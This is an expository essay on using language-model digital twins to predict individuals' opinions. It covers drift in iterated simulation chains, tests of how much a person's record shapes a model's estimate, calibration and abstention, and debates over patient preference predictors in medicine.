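*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), whose prompt appeared earlier, provides the best evidence that a record can help predict how an individual responds to persuasion. The participants were 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or intended to within a month. Each rated ten messages about quitting, for example on how much a message would help them cope with a craving. The digital twins received seven of a person's ratings, along with details such as smoking habits and motivation, and predicted the other three.

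On a five-point scale, the best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on what the person was rating. Models without the seven earlier ratings were exactly right at most 39% of the time, so the earlier ratings clearly helped. On a three-point scale (negative, neutral, positive), the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time. Their kappas reached a modest 0.30.

It isn't clear how much the twins learned about which messages suit which person. Some people rate everything highly, and a twin could pick that up from seven earlier ratings without understanding the messages. The improvement could therefore come mostly from what Ahn and colleagues call the person signal. The statistical models in the comparison used traits such as age and nicotine dependence but not the earlier ratings, so comparing the twins with them can't show whether this happened. Predicting each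 person's most common earlier rating would have been a more useful comparison.

The participants were also judging how helpful a message would be, and the researchers didn't measure whether it changed anyone's opinion or smoking. People can rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it. But ratings like these are easy to collect, and a researcher could add them to Ana's record. Ana could read ten short arguments about insect welfare, rate each one, and give her opinion on public spending before the first argument and after each one. The model would receive her reactions to the first seven and predict how the last three changed her opinion. The researcher would compare its predictions with two simple ones, that her opinion wouldn't change and that it would change by her average so far. An afternoon's test wouldn't show how a year of reading would change her opinion, but if the model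 couldn't beat the two simple predictions over three short arguments, there would be little reason to trust its forecast for the year.

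## Why long chains of simulated reflection drift towards the model

A researcher who wants more than a single number could simulate Ana's year of reading one month at a time. The model writes her view after one month, the researcher puts that view into the next prompt, the model writes her view after two months, and so on. Each new view can look like a small, reasonable revision of the last. Under certain conditions, though, the view at the end of a long chain depends only on the model, not on Ana's starting view.

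### Learners who learn from each other

This result comes from research on how languages change. People learn a language from others who learned it the same way. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed a simple version of this process, called iterated learning. The first learner hears some sentences, infers a language that could have produced them, and uses it to produce new sentences. The second learner hears only the new sentences and does the same for the third.

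Learner $n$ receives data $d_{n-1}$ from the previous learner and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each possible view $h$:

$$p(h \mid d_{n-1}) \propto p(d_{n-1} \mid h)\, p(h)$$

The learner then draws a view $h_n$ at random with these probabilities and produces new data $d_n$ from it. In Ana's chain, $h$ is her view of insect welfare, $d$ is what the model writes about it at one step, and $p(h)$ is the simulator prior.

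Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the probability of finding a learner with any particular view approaches that view's prior probability, whatever data the first learner received. The main step in the proof is to show that the prior reproduces itself. If the learners' views already follow the prior, data $d$ turns up with its overall probability $p(d)$, and the next learner holds view $h$ with probability

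$$\sum_d p(h \mid d)\, p(d) = \sum_d p(d \mid h)\, p(h) = p(h)$$

A standard theorem about random processes then guarantees that the chain approaches this distribution from any starting point. Intuitively, the starting data is a single piece of evidence, while the prior affects every learner's inference.

The proof requires that all the learners share the same prior, judge correctly how likely each view is to produce the data they see, and see only the previous learner's output. The chain must also be able to get from any view to any other, since otherwise it could get stuck on one view.

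Learners might also pick the most likely view instead of drawing one at random, and this can exaggerate the prior. In one of Griffiths and Kalish's examples, there are two languages, and each learner hears one utterance. Suppose the languages agree half the time, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and the prior gives one language a probability of 60%. That language ends up with a probability of 60% if learners draw at random, but about 95% if they pick the most likely language. The 95% figure would be the same for a prior of 55% or 90%. Real simulations may be closer to the case where learners pick the most likely language, because an assistant's answers vary little.

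### Ten steps with Ana

With normal distributions, the drift follows a simple formula. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, showed that the expected distance from the prior mean $m$ shrinks by the same factor $c$ at every step. If the chain starts at $h_0$, the expected view after $n$ steps is

$$m + c^n (h_0 - m)$$

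The factor $c$ is the weight from the shrinkage formula, with the model's previous output in place of the record. In this example, the prior mean is 70, Ana starts at 30, and each step keeps 0.8 of her distance from that mean. The table also shows someone who starts at 95, and a second run for Ana with her record in every prompt.

| Steps | Ana, starting at 30 | Someone starting at 95 | Ana, with her record in every prompt |
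|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 90.0 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 86.0 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 56.9 | 78.2 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 65.7 | 72.7 | 58.6 |
| 20 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 61.6 |

Averaged over many runs, two people who began 65 points apart are 7 points apart after ten steps, although neither has read anything. Single runs of Ana's chain would have a standard deviation of about 10 by then, so one might end at 55 and another at 75. A researcher who ran the chain once could easily miss the drift.

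The obvious fix is to put Ana's record in every prompt, which changes where the chain ends. The same proof applies with $p(h \mid r)$, the model's distribution given her record, in place of the prior. The chain would settle around 38 for the near question about hospital wards and animal shelters. For the insect question, it would settle around 62, as in the last column, which is still much closer to the prior than to the 30 that her record pointed to. A single prompt containing the record would have produced the same answer, so the extra steps would have added only an account of how Ana reached it.

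Passing on more information at each step slows the drift. If each step gave the next one four times as much evidence about Ana's current view, $c$ would rise from 0.8 to about 0.94, and the expected answer after ten steps would be 48 instead of 66. Griffiths and colleagues tested this with people. Participants learned how the length of one bar related to the length of another, and each person's answers became the next person's training examples. People tend to expect the two lengths to increase together, but the first person in each chain learned the opposite. When each person saw 4 examples, all five chains switched to the expected relationship within ten generations. With 40 examples, three of the five chains still hadn't switched after eleven generations. So Ana's view should drift more slowly if each step passes on several pages of notes instead of a number, provided the notes contain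 more about what she thinks.

A chain can also improve on its starting point if new evidence comes in along the way. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, concluded from mathematical models and experiments that watching other learners isn't enough for knowledge to accumulate, but that it can accumulate when learners tell each other how plausible they find the different possibilities. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes chains of eight people playing unfamiliar video games. Each player had only two lives and left a message for the next, and the chains improved almost as individuals with unlimited lives did. The games kept correcting the players' mistakes. Real books could similarly correct false beliefs about insects in Ana's chain, but not a false belief about how Ana would react to the books.

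### Using chains to reveal a model's prior

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the drift to measure GPT-4's priors. For male lifespans, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity they studied, and the answers settled after 1 to 11 steps. For lifespans, film takings, baking times and three other everyday quantities, the most common final answers matched those from similar chains run with people.

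This agreement doesn't prove that the chains found GPT-4's prior. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, repeated two of the tasks with six models and found that a chain can end in a "false prior". In one task, the model is given the results of ten coin flips and predicts how many heads there would be in 100. A computer then simulates ten new flips at the predicted rate for the model's next prediction. Suppose a model always repeats the proportion it was given, so that seven heads in ten become 70 in 100. Random variation will eventually produce ten heads or ten tails, and every later prediction will then stay the same. The final answers cluster at the two extremes, as they did in the original GPT-4 chains, even though they don't reflect any prior about coins.

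Cui and Yu's test starts the chain from different values. GPT-4o-mini's final answers depended on the starting value almost exactly as they would under simple repetition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers clustered around 50% heads from every start. The test isn't perfect, because GPT-4o ended near 100% heads almost regardless of the start, probably because it avoided predicting zero heads and so the chain could get stuck only at all heads. On lifespans, all six models reached similar answers from any start.

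### Simulated partisans

These chains concern the model's own estimates, whereas Ana's chain has to keep track of a person. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) published an early study of that problem, *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They wrote background stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, had GPT-3.5 play them in debates on topics such as climate change and gun violence, and repeatedly asked for their opinions on a 0–10 scale. A "default" agent, whose only instruction was "You are an American", represented the model's own leaning.

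The default agent kept its position, and the partisans moved towards it, even when it took no part in the discussion and when Republicans talked only to other Republicans. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite a comparable study of real Labour and Conservative supporters in England, in which discussion among like-minded people made the two sides more polarised.

The best evidence that the model caused the drift comes from an experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on answers it had given while playing a Republican, then reran the debates with the original background stories. The default agent's opinions moved in a Republican direction, and the simulated partisans' opinions moved with them.

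*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) later measured this pull more precisely by fitting a statistical model to discussions between simulated people. Opinions settled after one or two exchanges. For most models, the pull towards the opinion the model gave when asked alone was stronger than any other influence, including what the other speaker said. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites another study in which adding such a pull to the usual equations of opinion change made them fit networks of simulated people much better.

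The drift differs between models. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents from some model families were drawn towards their own initial opinions, while others were drawn elsewhere and left the group's initial range of opinions. Averaging each other's opinions could not have taken them outside that range. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes the evidence as largely qualitative and notes that researchers had not compared several equations of opinion change across different models under matched conditions.

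### When the prompt keeps the history

Taubenfeld and colleagues' results aren't an instance of the theorem, because their debates break one of its conditions. Each agent saw its background story and the whole conversation at every turn, not just the previous reply. An ideal Bayesian learner with the full history wouldn't drift on average, because its own earlier outputs contain no new information. Falck and colleagues tested language models for this property and found that they lack it. If Ana's starting view of 30 stayed in the prompt and the model were an ideal Bayesian learner, her expected answer would move to 38 at the first step and still be 38 at the tenth.

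The background stories also came from a prompt that specified the person's position on each debated subject. With evidence this direct, even the view a chain settles on should be close to the person's stated view. The partisans' movement therefore looks like a failure to weigh the record properly. This is worse than the drift in the theorem, because putting the record in every prompt doesn't fix it. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), an earlier paper extended the theorem to language models, but only by assuming that they learn from prompts in an approximately Bayesian way.

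A long history can also pull a model away from its prior. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked assistants with no assigned character for their positions, gave them a task, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts. Both models moved away from their own first answers, which is the opposite of the drift in Ana's chain.

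The assistants changed their positions less often when they searched for material themselves (2% to 11% of the time, depending on the model) than when the researchers chose the texts (7% to 27%). If this carries over to simulated people, Ana will be less likely to change her mind when she picks her own books. Whether the books are real matters even more, because a model that invents summaries of imaginary books will probably fill them with the arguments it is already most likely to produce, and its prior can then influence Ana's conclusions again.

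In other simulations, agents hardly change their views. In the debates that Jang and colleagues ran, reminding agents of their chosen side nearly stopped them from changing their minds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told agents their own previous answer and how many of their peers disagreed. The agents mostly kept their answer until disagreement passed a certain level, then changed it abruptly. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, that level was more than 70% of its peers, while for GPT-4o-mini a minority was enough. In such a simulation, Ana's view could stay at 30 for eight months and jump to 75 in the ninth, and the choice of model would determine when it jumped.

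### Drift or good reasoning

A simulated Ana could end near the model's prior even without drift. Real people sometimes converge when they think something through, because some arguments are better than others, and the model's prior may already reflect the better ones. Starting the chain from several different views won't distinguish this from drift, since a convincing argument and a strong prior could each lead every simulation to the same conclusion.

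A more informative control is a chain that only rephrases Ana's view. At each step, the researcher asks the model to restate the view in fresh words, and passes the restatement on. Reasoning can't explain any movement in this chain. If her view moved from 30 to 60 in this chain, and from 30 to 64 in a chain of the same length with real books, most of the movement would have happened without the books.

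The researcher can also keep the books the same and change the model. Taubenfeld and colleagues' fine-tuning makes this possible by producing two versions of a model with different leanings and otherwise similar abilities. If the versions reach very different conclusions after reading the same material, their leanings have probably determined the result. If they reach similar conclusions, the arguments may have determined it, though the two versions could still share a prior that the fine-tuning didn't change. Replacing each argument with a weaker one on the same side would help to check whether the arguments are responsible, because a reader who is reasoning well should change its view less in response to weaker arguments.

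A chain could pass all these tests and still be wrong about Ana. It might reach the conclusion a careful reader would draw from the arguments, while Ana keeps returning to her experience of triage and gives the arguments less weight. To check for this, researchers would need to have real people with different starting views do the reading and report their opinions every month. If those who started at 30 and those who started at 95 were still 40 points apart at the end of the year, while their simulations were 7 points apart, the chain would have removed a difference that remained after real reflection.

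## Finding out how much of one answer came from the person

Most of the tests so far need answers from hundreds of real people. Someone with only a model, Ana's record and an estimate of 62 can still learn a lot about where the estimate came from by asking the model the same question with different information about the person.

### Repeating the question with other records

The question and the description of the year of reading stay the same in every prompt. In the invented results below, the model estimates how likely each answer is. Each cell gives the middle of that estimate, followed by the range that holds 80% of the probability. The middle column is for the earlier question about moving money from hospital wards to animal shelters, which is much closer to what Ana discussed in her interview.

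| What the model receives | Wards to shelters | Insect welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person (empty persona) | 70 (57–83) | 70 (57–83) |
| Ana's age, sex and occupation | 62 (50–74) | 64 (52–76) |
| Another retired nurse's record (average of ten) | 58 | 65 |
| Ana's record | 38 (32–44) | 62 (51–73) |

Ana's record moves the estimate on insects 8 points away from the model's prior. Three facts about her background account for 6 of those points, so the rest of the interview and a few hundred survey answers add only 2.

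The comparison includes other nurses' records because a long transcript might shift the estimate whoever it describes. A model may give a more sympathetic answer after reading two hours of someone's life story. One other nurse isn't enough, since any two nurses may really disagree. Suppose the ten estimates on insects run from 60 to 70, and three are lower than Ana's. Then nothing in her record sets her apart from other retired nurses on this question. If the ten estimates on animal shelters run from 36 to 75 and only one is lower than hers, her record clearly sets her apart on that question.

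*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control for a system that adapts a model to one person's values. It measured how much a person's own profile improved predictions over an average profile and over someone else's. Only the second comparison rules out a gain that any real person's profile would give. Ahn and colleagues swapped records across whole datasets, which also scrambled people's ages, sexes and incomes. Choosing other retired nurses mostly avoids this.

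Ana's record can be informative even if it barely shifts the estimate, because strong evidence that her view is close to the average would still narrow the range. But in the table, the range on insects is 26 points wide with no information, 24 with her background and 22 with her full record, so the record has hardly reduced the model's uncertainty.

The last step is to repeat the earlier ones with other models. Suppose a second model goes from 52 with no information to 48 with Ana's record, and a third goes from 81 to 76. Her record lowers all three models' estimates by 4 to 8 points, but the final estimates are up to 28 points apart. In that case, the choice of model affects the answer far more than her record does. The 62 could fairly be described as one model's estimate for a retired nurse, adjusted by about 2 points for Ana.

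### What the comparisons leave open

These comparisons measure only influence, and a record can influence an answer without making it more accurate. Park and colleagues looked at cases in which a fuller description changed the answer the model gave from demographics alone. Short paragraphs that people had written about themselves changed about a quarter of the answers. The new answers were right 39% of the time, while the demographic answers they replaced would have been right 42% of the time. When the description consisted of an interview and survey answers, the new answers were right 64% of the time and the demographic ones about a quarter of the time.

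Suchecki and Florès found that profiles strongly influenced two models' answers, but the answers matched the typical person with a given profile better than the individual it described. They estimated the typical answer of real people with each profile. The models' answers correlated with this typical answer at 0.59 and 0.55, about twice their correlations with the answers of the individuals whose profiles they had. Comparing Ana with other nurses would reveal a stereotype about nurses, but not one about people who talk fondly of animals, because that influence would look personal to Ana.

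Agreement between models isn't much reassurance either. Models trained on similar text may share a prior, and in the ChangeMyView study their answers agreed more with each other than with those of the people they were simulating. All three of Ana's models lowered their estimates when given her record, but all three could be making the same mistake about how someone who believes in triage would feel about beetles.

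A researcher could ask the model why it chose 62, and it might cite the stroke patients. But the explanation is more generated text, and it may not describe what actually changed the estimate. Deleting the stroke patients from the transcript and running the prompt again is a better test of their influence, though it can understate it. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential fact in each profile, the second most influential fact took its place on 13 of 15 questions. When they withheld the top three, the remaining facts made up for only 14% to 19% of what those three had contributed. Deletion therefore works better if the researcher removes related passages together.

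*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) points out that putting a person's record in a prompt doesn't specify how each piece of evidence should affect the prediction. Its system instead learns explicit rules for when a fact about the person should change an answer, and in which direction, so the stated reason is part of the procedure that produced the answer. But the rules are specific to each task, so predicting what someone would think about insects after a year of reading would require its own rules and some data to learn them from.

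### A personality test with and without the person's posts

The personality study by Di Cursi and colleagues shows why the run without a record matters. Its four models worked from the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging 867 words per person. The table shows the models' average error in openness, on a scale from 1 to 5, when they answered one question at a time.

| Prediction | With posts | Without posts |
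|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Random draws from a large internet sample's scores | – | 0.68 |

Gemma did slightly better without reading the person's posts, and Llama 3.1 also scored 0.47 without them. All these results beat the random draws, so a researcher who made only that comparison could easily conclude that the models had learned something about each person.

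This is probably because these users were unusually open to new experience. Half of them scored 4.25 or more, so a model that describes an open-minded person by default will be close to most of them. Random draws are also a weak standard. The users' scores had a standard deviation of 0.62, so if the scores were roughly normal, giving everyone the group's average would produce an error of about 0.49. GPT-4 did no better than that when given the posts, although it was not told the average.

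Posts helped in some cases. They cut Llama's error on agreeableness to 0.68 when it filled in the whole questionnaire at once, but this mostly corrected the very poor default described earlier. Giving the model more of a person's posts did not steadily reduce the error.

Checking whether a model has used people's posts requires people with extreme scores, because the default answer is already about right for those with average scores. GPT-4's average error on openness, for example, was low even though its errors were large for people with low scores, as described earlier. On most traits, the models' answers for unusual people drifted towards the average. The clearest exception was GPT-4 on agreeableness, where the posts helped most with the least agreeable users.

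A model can make large errors at the extremes even when it uses a record well. Zhang and Ma found that every model they tested tended to overestimate low scores and underestimate high ones, and shrinkage would make even the best possible predictor do the same with a weak record. It is more useful to check whether adding the record reduces the error for unusual people. In Zhang and Ma's personality tests, the bias toward the middle was smallest when models had the full record or the parts most relevant to personality.

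Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's true personality scores instead of posts. Only GPT-4 used these convincingly, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. The other three, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, often failed to reproduce an unusual personality even when the prompt described it exactly. None of the four models is recent, so the study is more useful as support for its testing method than as evidence of what current models can do.

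The same test would work on Ana's existing record. A researcher could pick the survey answers on which she differs most from other people, delete each one in turn along with any near-duplicates, and ask the model to predict it. Some of her unusual answers will be noise, so no model would recover them all. But if the model predicts an average answer every time, we have little reason to expect it to predict her view of insects correctly if that view is unusual.

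### Whether a model knows when it is guessing

A model that can't predict someone's answer is still useful if its probabilities make that clear. Park and colleagues tested this by asking for the probability of each possible answer and computing a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigned to an answer, and $o_i$ is 1 if the person chose that answer and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for "yes" scores 0.09 if the person says yes and 0.49 if they say no, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The forecast scores of 0.03, 0.21 and 0.28 reported earlier are based on Brier scores.

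How good the forecasts are depends on their calibration and resolution. Forecasts are well calibrated if answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate answers people often gave from answers they rarely gave.

| Record | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.0001 | 0.062 |
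| Interview | 0.0004 | 0.089 |
| Interview and survey | 0.0014 | 0.102 |

Always forecasting the sample's distribution would give a resolution of about 0.057. So the demographic simulations were almost perfectly calibrated but added very little information about any one person. The fuller records added much more information and were almost as well calibrated.

This is good evidence that a recent model's confidence matches, on average, its accuracy in predicting people's present opinions. It also shows that a probability can be well calibrated without using information about the person. If the model gives everyone, including Ana, a 60% chance of supporting a policy, the figure may be well calibrated even though it reflects nothing specific to her.

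The result may not carry over to reflective views. A model can be well calibrated across 150 survey questions overall and still be overconfident on an unusual kind of question. The General Social Survey is also one of the best-known surveys in the world. On factual questions, the confidence that models express in words is often too high, according to research reviewed in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

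### Asking Ana more questions

If the record doesn't settle a question, the obvious thing to do is ask the person something that might. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) describes a way of choosing what to ask. For each possible question $x$, the model simulates the answers and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty about the target $Z$:

$$\text{expected gain}(x) = H(Z) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(Z \mid \text{answer to } x)\big]$$

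$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to Ana ending up above or below 62, so the entropy is 1 bit. One question it could put to her is whether she would spend scarce money on pain relief for a patient whose only sign of pain is a flinch. If the model assigns equal probability to yes and no, and either answer would change the odds to 80–20, the remaining entropy is 0.72 bits and the gain is 0.28 bits. Asking whether she has a pet might change the odds only to 55–45, for a gain of less than 0.01 bits.

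The model calculates these gains from its own predictions. If those predictions wrongly link owning a pet to caring about beetles, the model will select a question about pets, and the answer will raise its confidence for no good reason. The paper's mathematical guarantee weakens as the model's predictions depart from people's real answers.

Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that well-chosen questions help. They trained a system on answers from 3,956 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, then used it to choose questions for new respondents. It stopped when the best remaining question was expected to add too little information. After asking 6% of the questionnaire, it achieved 94% of the accuracy gain that came from using all of a person's available answers. Standard adaptive testing achieved at most 42%.

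But this system was predicting answers to questions about present values, and thousands of other people had already answered those questions. There is no comparable evidence for predicting what someone would think after a year of study. It seems most promising to ask Ana what she thinks about insect welfare now and how she reacts to a few short arguments, but nobody has measured how much her answers would help.

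### Giving a range

A range represents uncertainty better than a single number only if it is wide enough. The easiest method, running the same prompt many times and measuring how much the answers vary, gives a range that is far too narrow. When Park and colleagues ran their interview simulations twice, the answers matched 96% of the time, although only 69% of the simulations' answers were right. Suchecki and Florès found that the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles left unexplained. If both kinds of variation were normally distributed, a range from repeated runs meant to include 80% of people with a given profile would include only about a third of them, even if it were centred correctly.

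Asking the model for probabilities is better, given Park and colleagues' results on calibration. But for Ana, a range from one model leaves out the disagreement between models. The first model's range on insects was 51 to 73, and the other two models' middle estimates, 48 and 76, both fall outside it. If their ranges are equally wide, a range covering all three models would run from about 37 to 87. This wider range gives a fairer picture of how little the estimates establish, though it may look useless. Nobody can yet say how often such ranges would contain people's real reflective views.

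### Declining to answer

The remaining option is for the model to give no answer, which researchers have studied mostly for factual questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026), the user chooses an acceptable error rate. The method uses questions with known answers to estimate how often the model is wrong at each level of uncertainty, with a margin for chance. It then lets the model answer only when its uncertainty is below a cutoff that keeps errors within the chosen rate. Guarantees of this kind depend on new questions resembling the ones used to set the cutoff. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested a rule on a different dataset from the one it was fitted to, and acknowledges that the rule has no such guarantee on the new dataset. For the views a person would reach on reflection, there is no set of known answers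 to use in setting a cutoff.

Such a method also wouldn't show whether an answer came from the person. If 95% of people agree on something, a model can safely predict Ana's answer without looking at her record. The model could instead decline to answer whenever the record makes no difference to its prediction. Researchers don't seem to have tested this rule on digital twins, but Park and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. Their simulations with an interview and survey answers gave the same answer as their demographic simulations 69% of the time. When the two differed, the fuller simulation was right 64% of the time. Since it was right 73% of the time overall, it must have been right about 77% of the time when the extra information made no difference.

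Declining in those cases would therefore have discarded the more accurate answers. They were probably more accurate because many were on questions where most people, or most people of a certain background, agree. The problem is that a reader may take such an answer as the person's own view. A model could still give the 62, but label it as an estimate for retired nurses in general rather than as Ana's view.

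Models may also be able to detect when a record has too little information. Di Cursi and colleagues told theirs to answer "NA" if a person's posts were too short or uninformative to settle a question, but they don't report how often the models did so or whether they did so at the right times.

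## Whether a simulation adds anything to the person's own record

A researcher could read what Ana said about stroke patients and triage in her transcript and judge from that, instead of asking a model for a number. Bioethicists have debated this choice in detail because doctors often have to treat patients who can no longer say what they want and who left no instructions.

In many countries, the guiding principle is then substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if able to decide, and the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. The factual question is usually easier than the one about Ana, because it concerns values the patient already held, not values they might come to hold after a year of study.

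### How well families predict a patient's choice

Doctors usually ask a surrogate, most often a relative. Nobody can check a surrogate's answer against the wishes of a patient in a coma, so researchers use hypothetical cases. They ask a person who can still make decisions about a situation such as whether they would want to be revived if their heart stopped after months in a coma. A surrogate separately predicts the person's answer.

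*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned.

This average covers very different questions. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates do better when the scenarios are more extreme, when they have to choose one option, and when researchers tell them to predict the patient's choice. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's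 well-being than about the patient's preferences, so some of the errors may not be failed predictions.

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that uses no information about the patient. The rule predicts that everyone wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody wants it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient, often for decades, gave surrogates no advantage. Both figures are above 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.

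*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* found something similar in 200 pairs asked about hypothetical strokes. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often guessing the patients' most common answer would have been right.

| Choice | Surrogates | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
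| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Even for the first choice, where surrogates were right 96% of the time, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Nearly everyone wanted the drug and nearly every surrogate predicted it, which required no knowledge of the individual. A system that beats surrogates may still be less accurate than always predicting the most common answer, a baseline that many digital twins failed to beat.

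### From population surveys to a personal model

These results led to a proposal to replace or assist surrogates with statistics, which Annette Rid and David Wendler set out formally in 2014 as the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan to use large surveys to collect information about people's background, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with certain characteristics would most likely choose.

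*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first working patient preference predictor that uses machine learning, built from the survey answers of 1,811 people in Switzerland. Its accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as surrogates' accuracy in other studies.

Critics of the original proposal objected that a prediction from someone's age, sex and religion ignores that person's own reasons, even if it is correct. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version, called the P4, meant to answer this objection. Developers would fine-tune a language model on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. They could give medically relevant text more weight by training the model on it more times. Doctors and relatives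 could then question the resulting digital twin.

Earp and colleagues expected the P4 to work even for patients who differ from other people of their background, and in situations that no survey had covered. How well it works for unusual patients depends on how much they wrote that bears on the decision, since shrinkage towards the prior harms predictions about them most when the record is thin. Earp and colleagues also acknowledged that families might trust a language model too much, because it can sound confident whether or not it has good grounds.

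Starke and Jox (2024) warned in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that a fine-tuned model might default to the views most common in its original training data while using the patient's favourite phrases. Its answers would then seem to represent the patient without reflecting what the patient wanted.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turned this worry into an argument against the whole design. It has four premises:

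1. A P4 has to meet two standards. Its answer should match what the patient would have chosen (accuracy), and it should rest on values the patient expressed, not on correlations in the population (justification).
2. Either the patient's writings contain evidence of this kind that bears on the decision, or they don't.
3. If they do, the P4's answer is good only because of that evidence. People would do better to read it directly, since they would also see when the patient wrote it, to whom and how seriously. Fine-tuning discards all of this.
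4. If they don't, the base model fills the gap with general patterns. The answer may happen to be right, but it lacks the required justification, and it misleads people if it seems to come from the patient's own words.

So a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. Marchegiani adds that nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular passages in its training text, so a family can't tell whether the answer came from the patient's writings.

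Her example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and her messages often repeat this view. Recently she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt it, but she kept telling her family that she agreed with the church because she feared their judgement. A model fine-tuned on all her messages would probably repeat the church's view, since it appears most often. Someone who read the messages with their dates and recipients might well conclude that she had changed her mind.

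Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. A doctor would type in a question, and the tool would find passages close to it in meaning, even if they used different words. It would show each passage verbatim with its date, source and a link to the original, and sort the passages into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them.

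Patients would lose more privacy with the tool than with a P4. Searching a patient's messages could reveal an affair to their family, for instance, or things other people had written in confidence. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

### Evidence that points somewhere without settling the matter

The second premise is true as stated, because evidence is either there or not. But the argument also depends on the evidence being so plain that reading it is better than relying on any model's inference from it, and Marchegiani's own sample results show that it seldom is. The imagined doctor asks whether Alice would want to be kept alive with severe brain damage and almost no chance of recovery. The tool returns three items, none of which answers the question: an email in which Alice calls her faith a big part of who she is, a message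 about not wanting to leave her children alone, and her registration as an organ donor.

The tool lists Alice's organ donor registration as a sign that she might refuse treatment. That inference is doubtful, since someone can want every possible treatment and still agree to donate their organs after death. The tool has to interpret passages to sort them into for and against, but its advantage is that a relative can see the registration and disagree with where the tool put it.

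Inference can add most when the evidence consists of many weak clues. Suppose Alice's messages contain twelve remarks about hating to depend on others, and each is 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse life support as from someone who would accept it. If the remarks are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the twelve ratios to give $1.3^{12}$, or about 23, which moves even odds to a 96% chance that she would refuse. If they repeat the same few attitudes and amount to only three independent clues, the chance is about 69%. A search for "life support" might find none of the twelve, and a relative who read them might not know how to combine them. A model could combine them, but it could also count one attitude twelve times and become far too confident.

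The figure of 1.3 is a fact about how people who make such remarks tend to choose, so it can't come from Alice. Marchegiani's example of a bad inference is a model that predicts refusal because the patient orders Chinese food and watches horror films, and she is right that these habits have nothing to do with the patient's values. But inferring "she would refuse a ventilator" from "she hated depending on others" also relies on general knowledge of people, whether a model or a sister makes the inference. So the justification standard can't exclude general patterns altogether. At most it can require that they connect something the patient valued to the decision.

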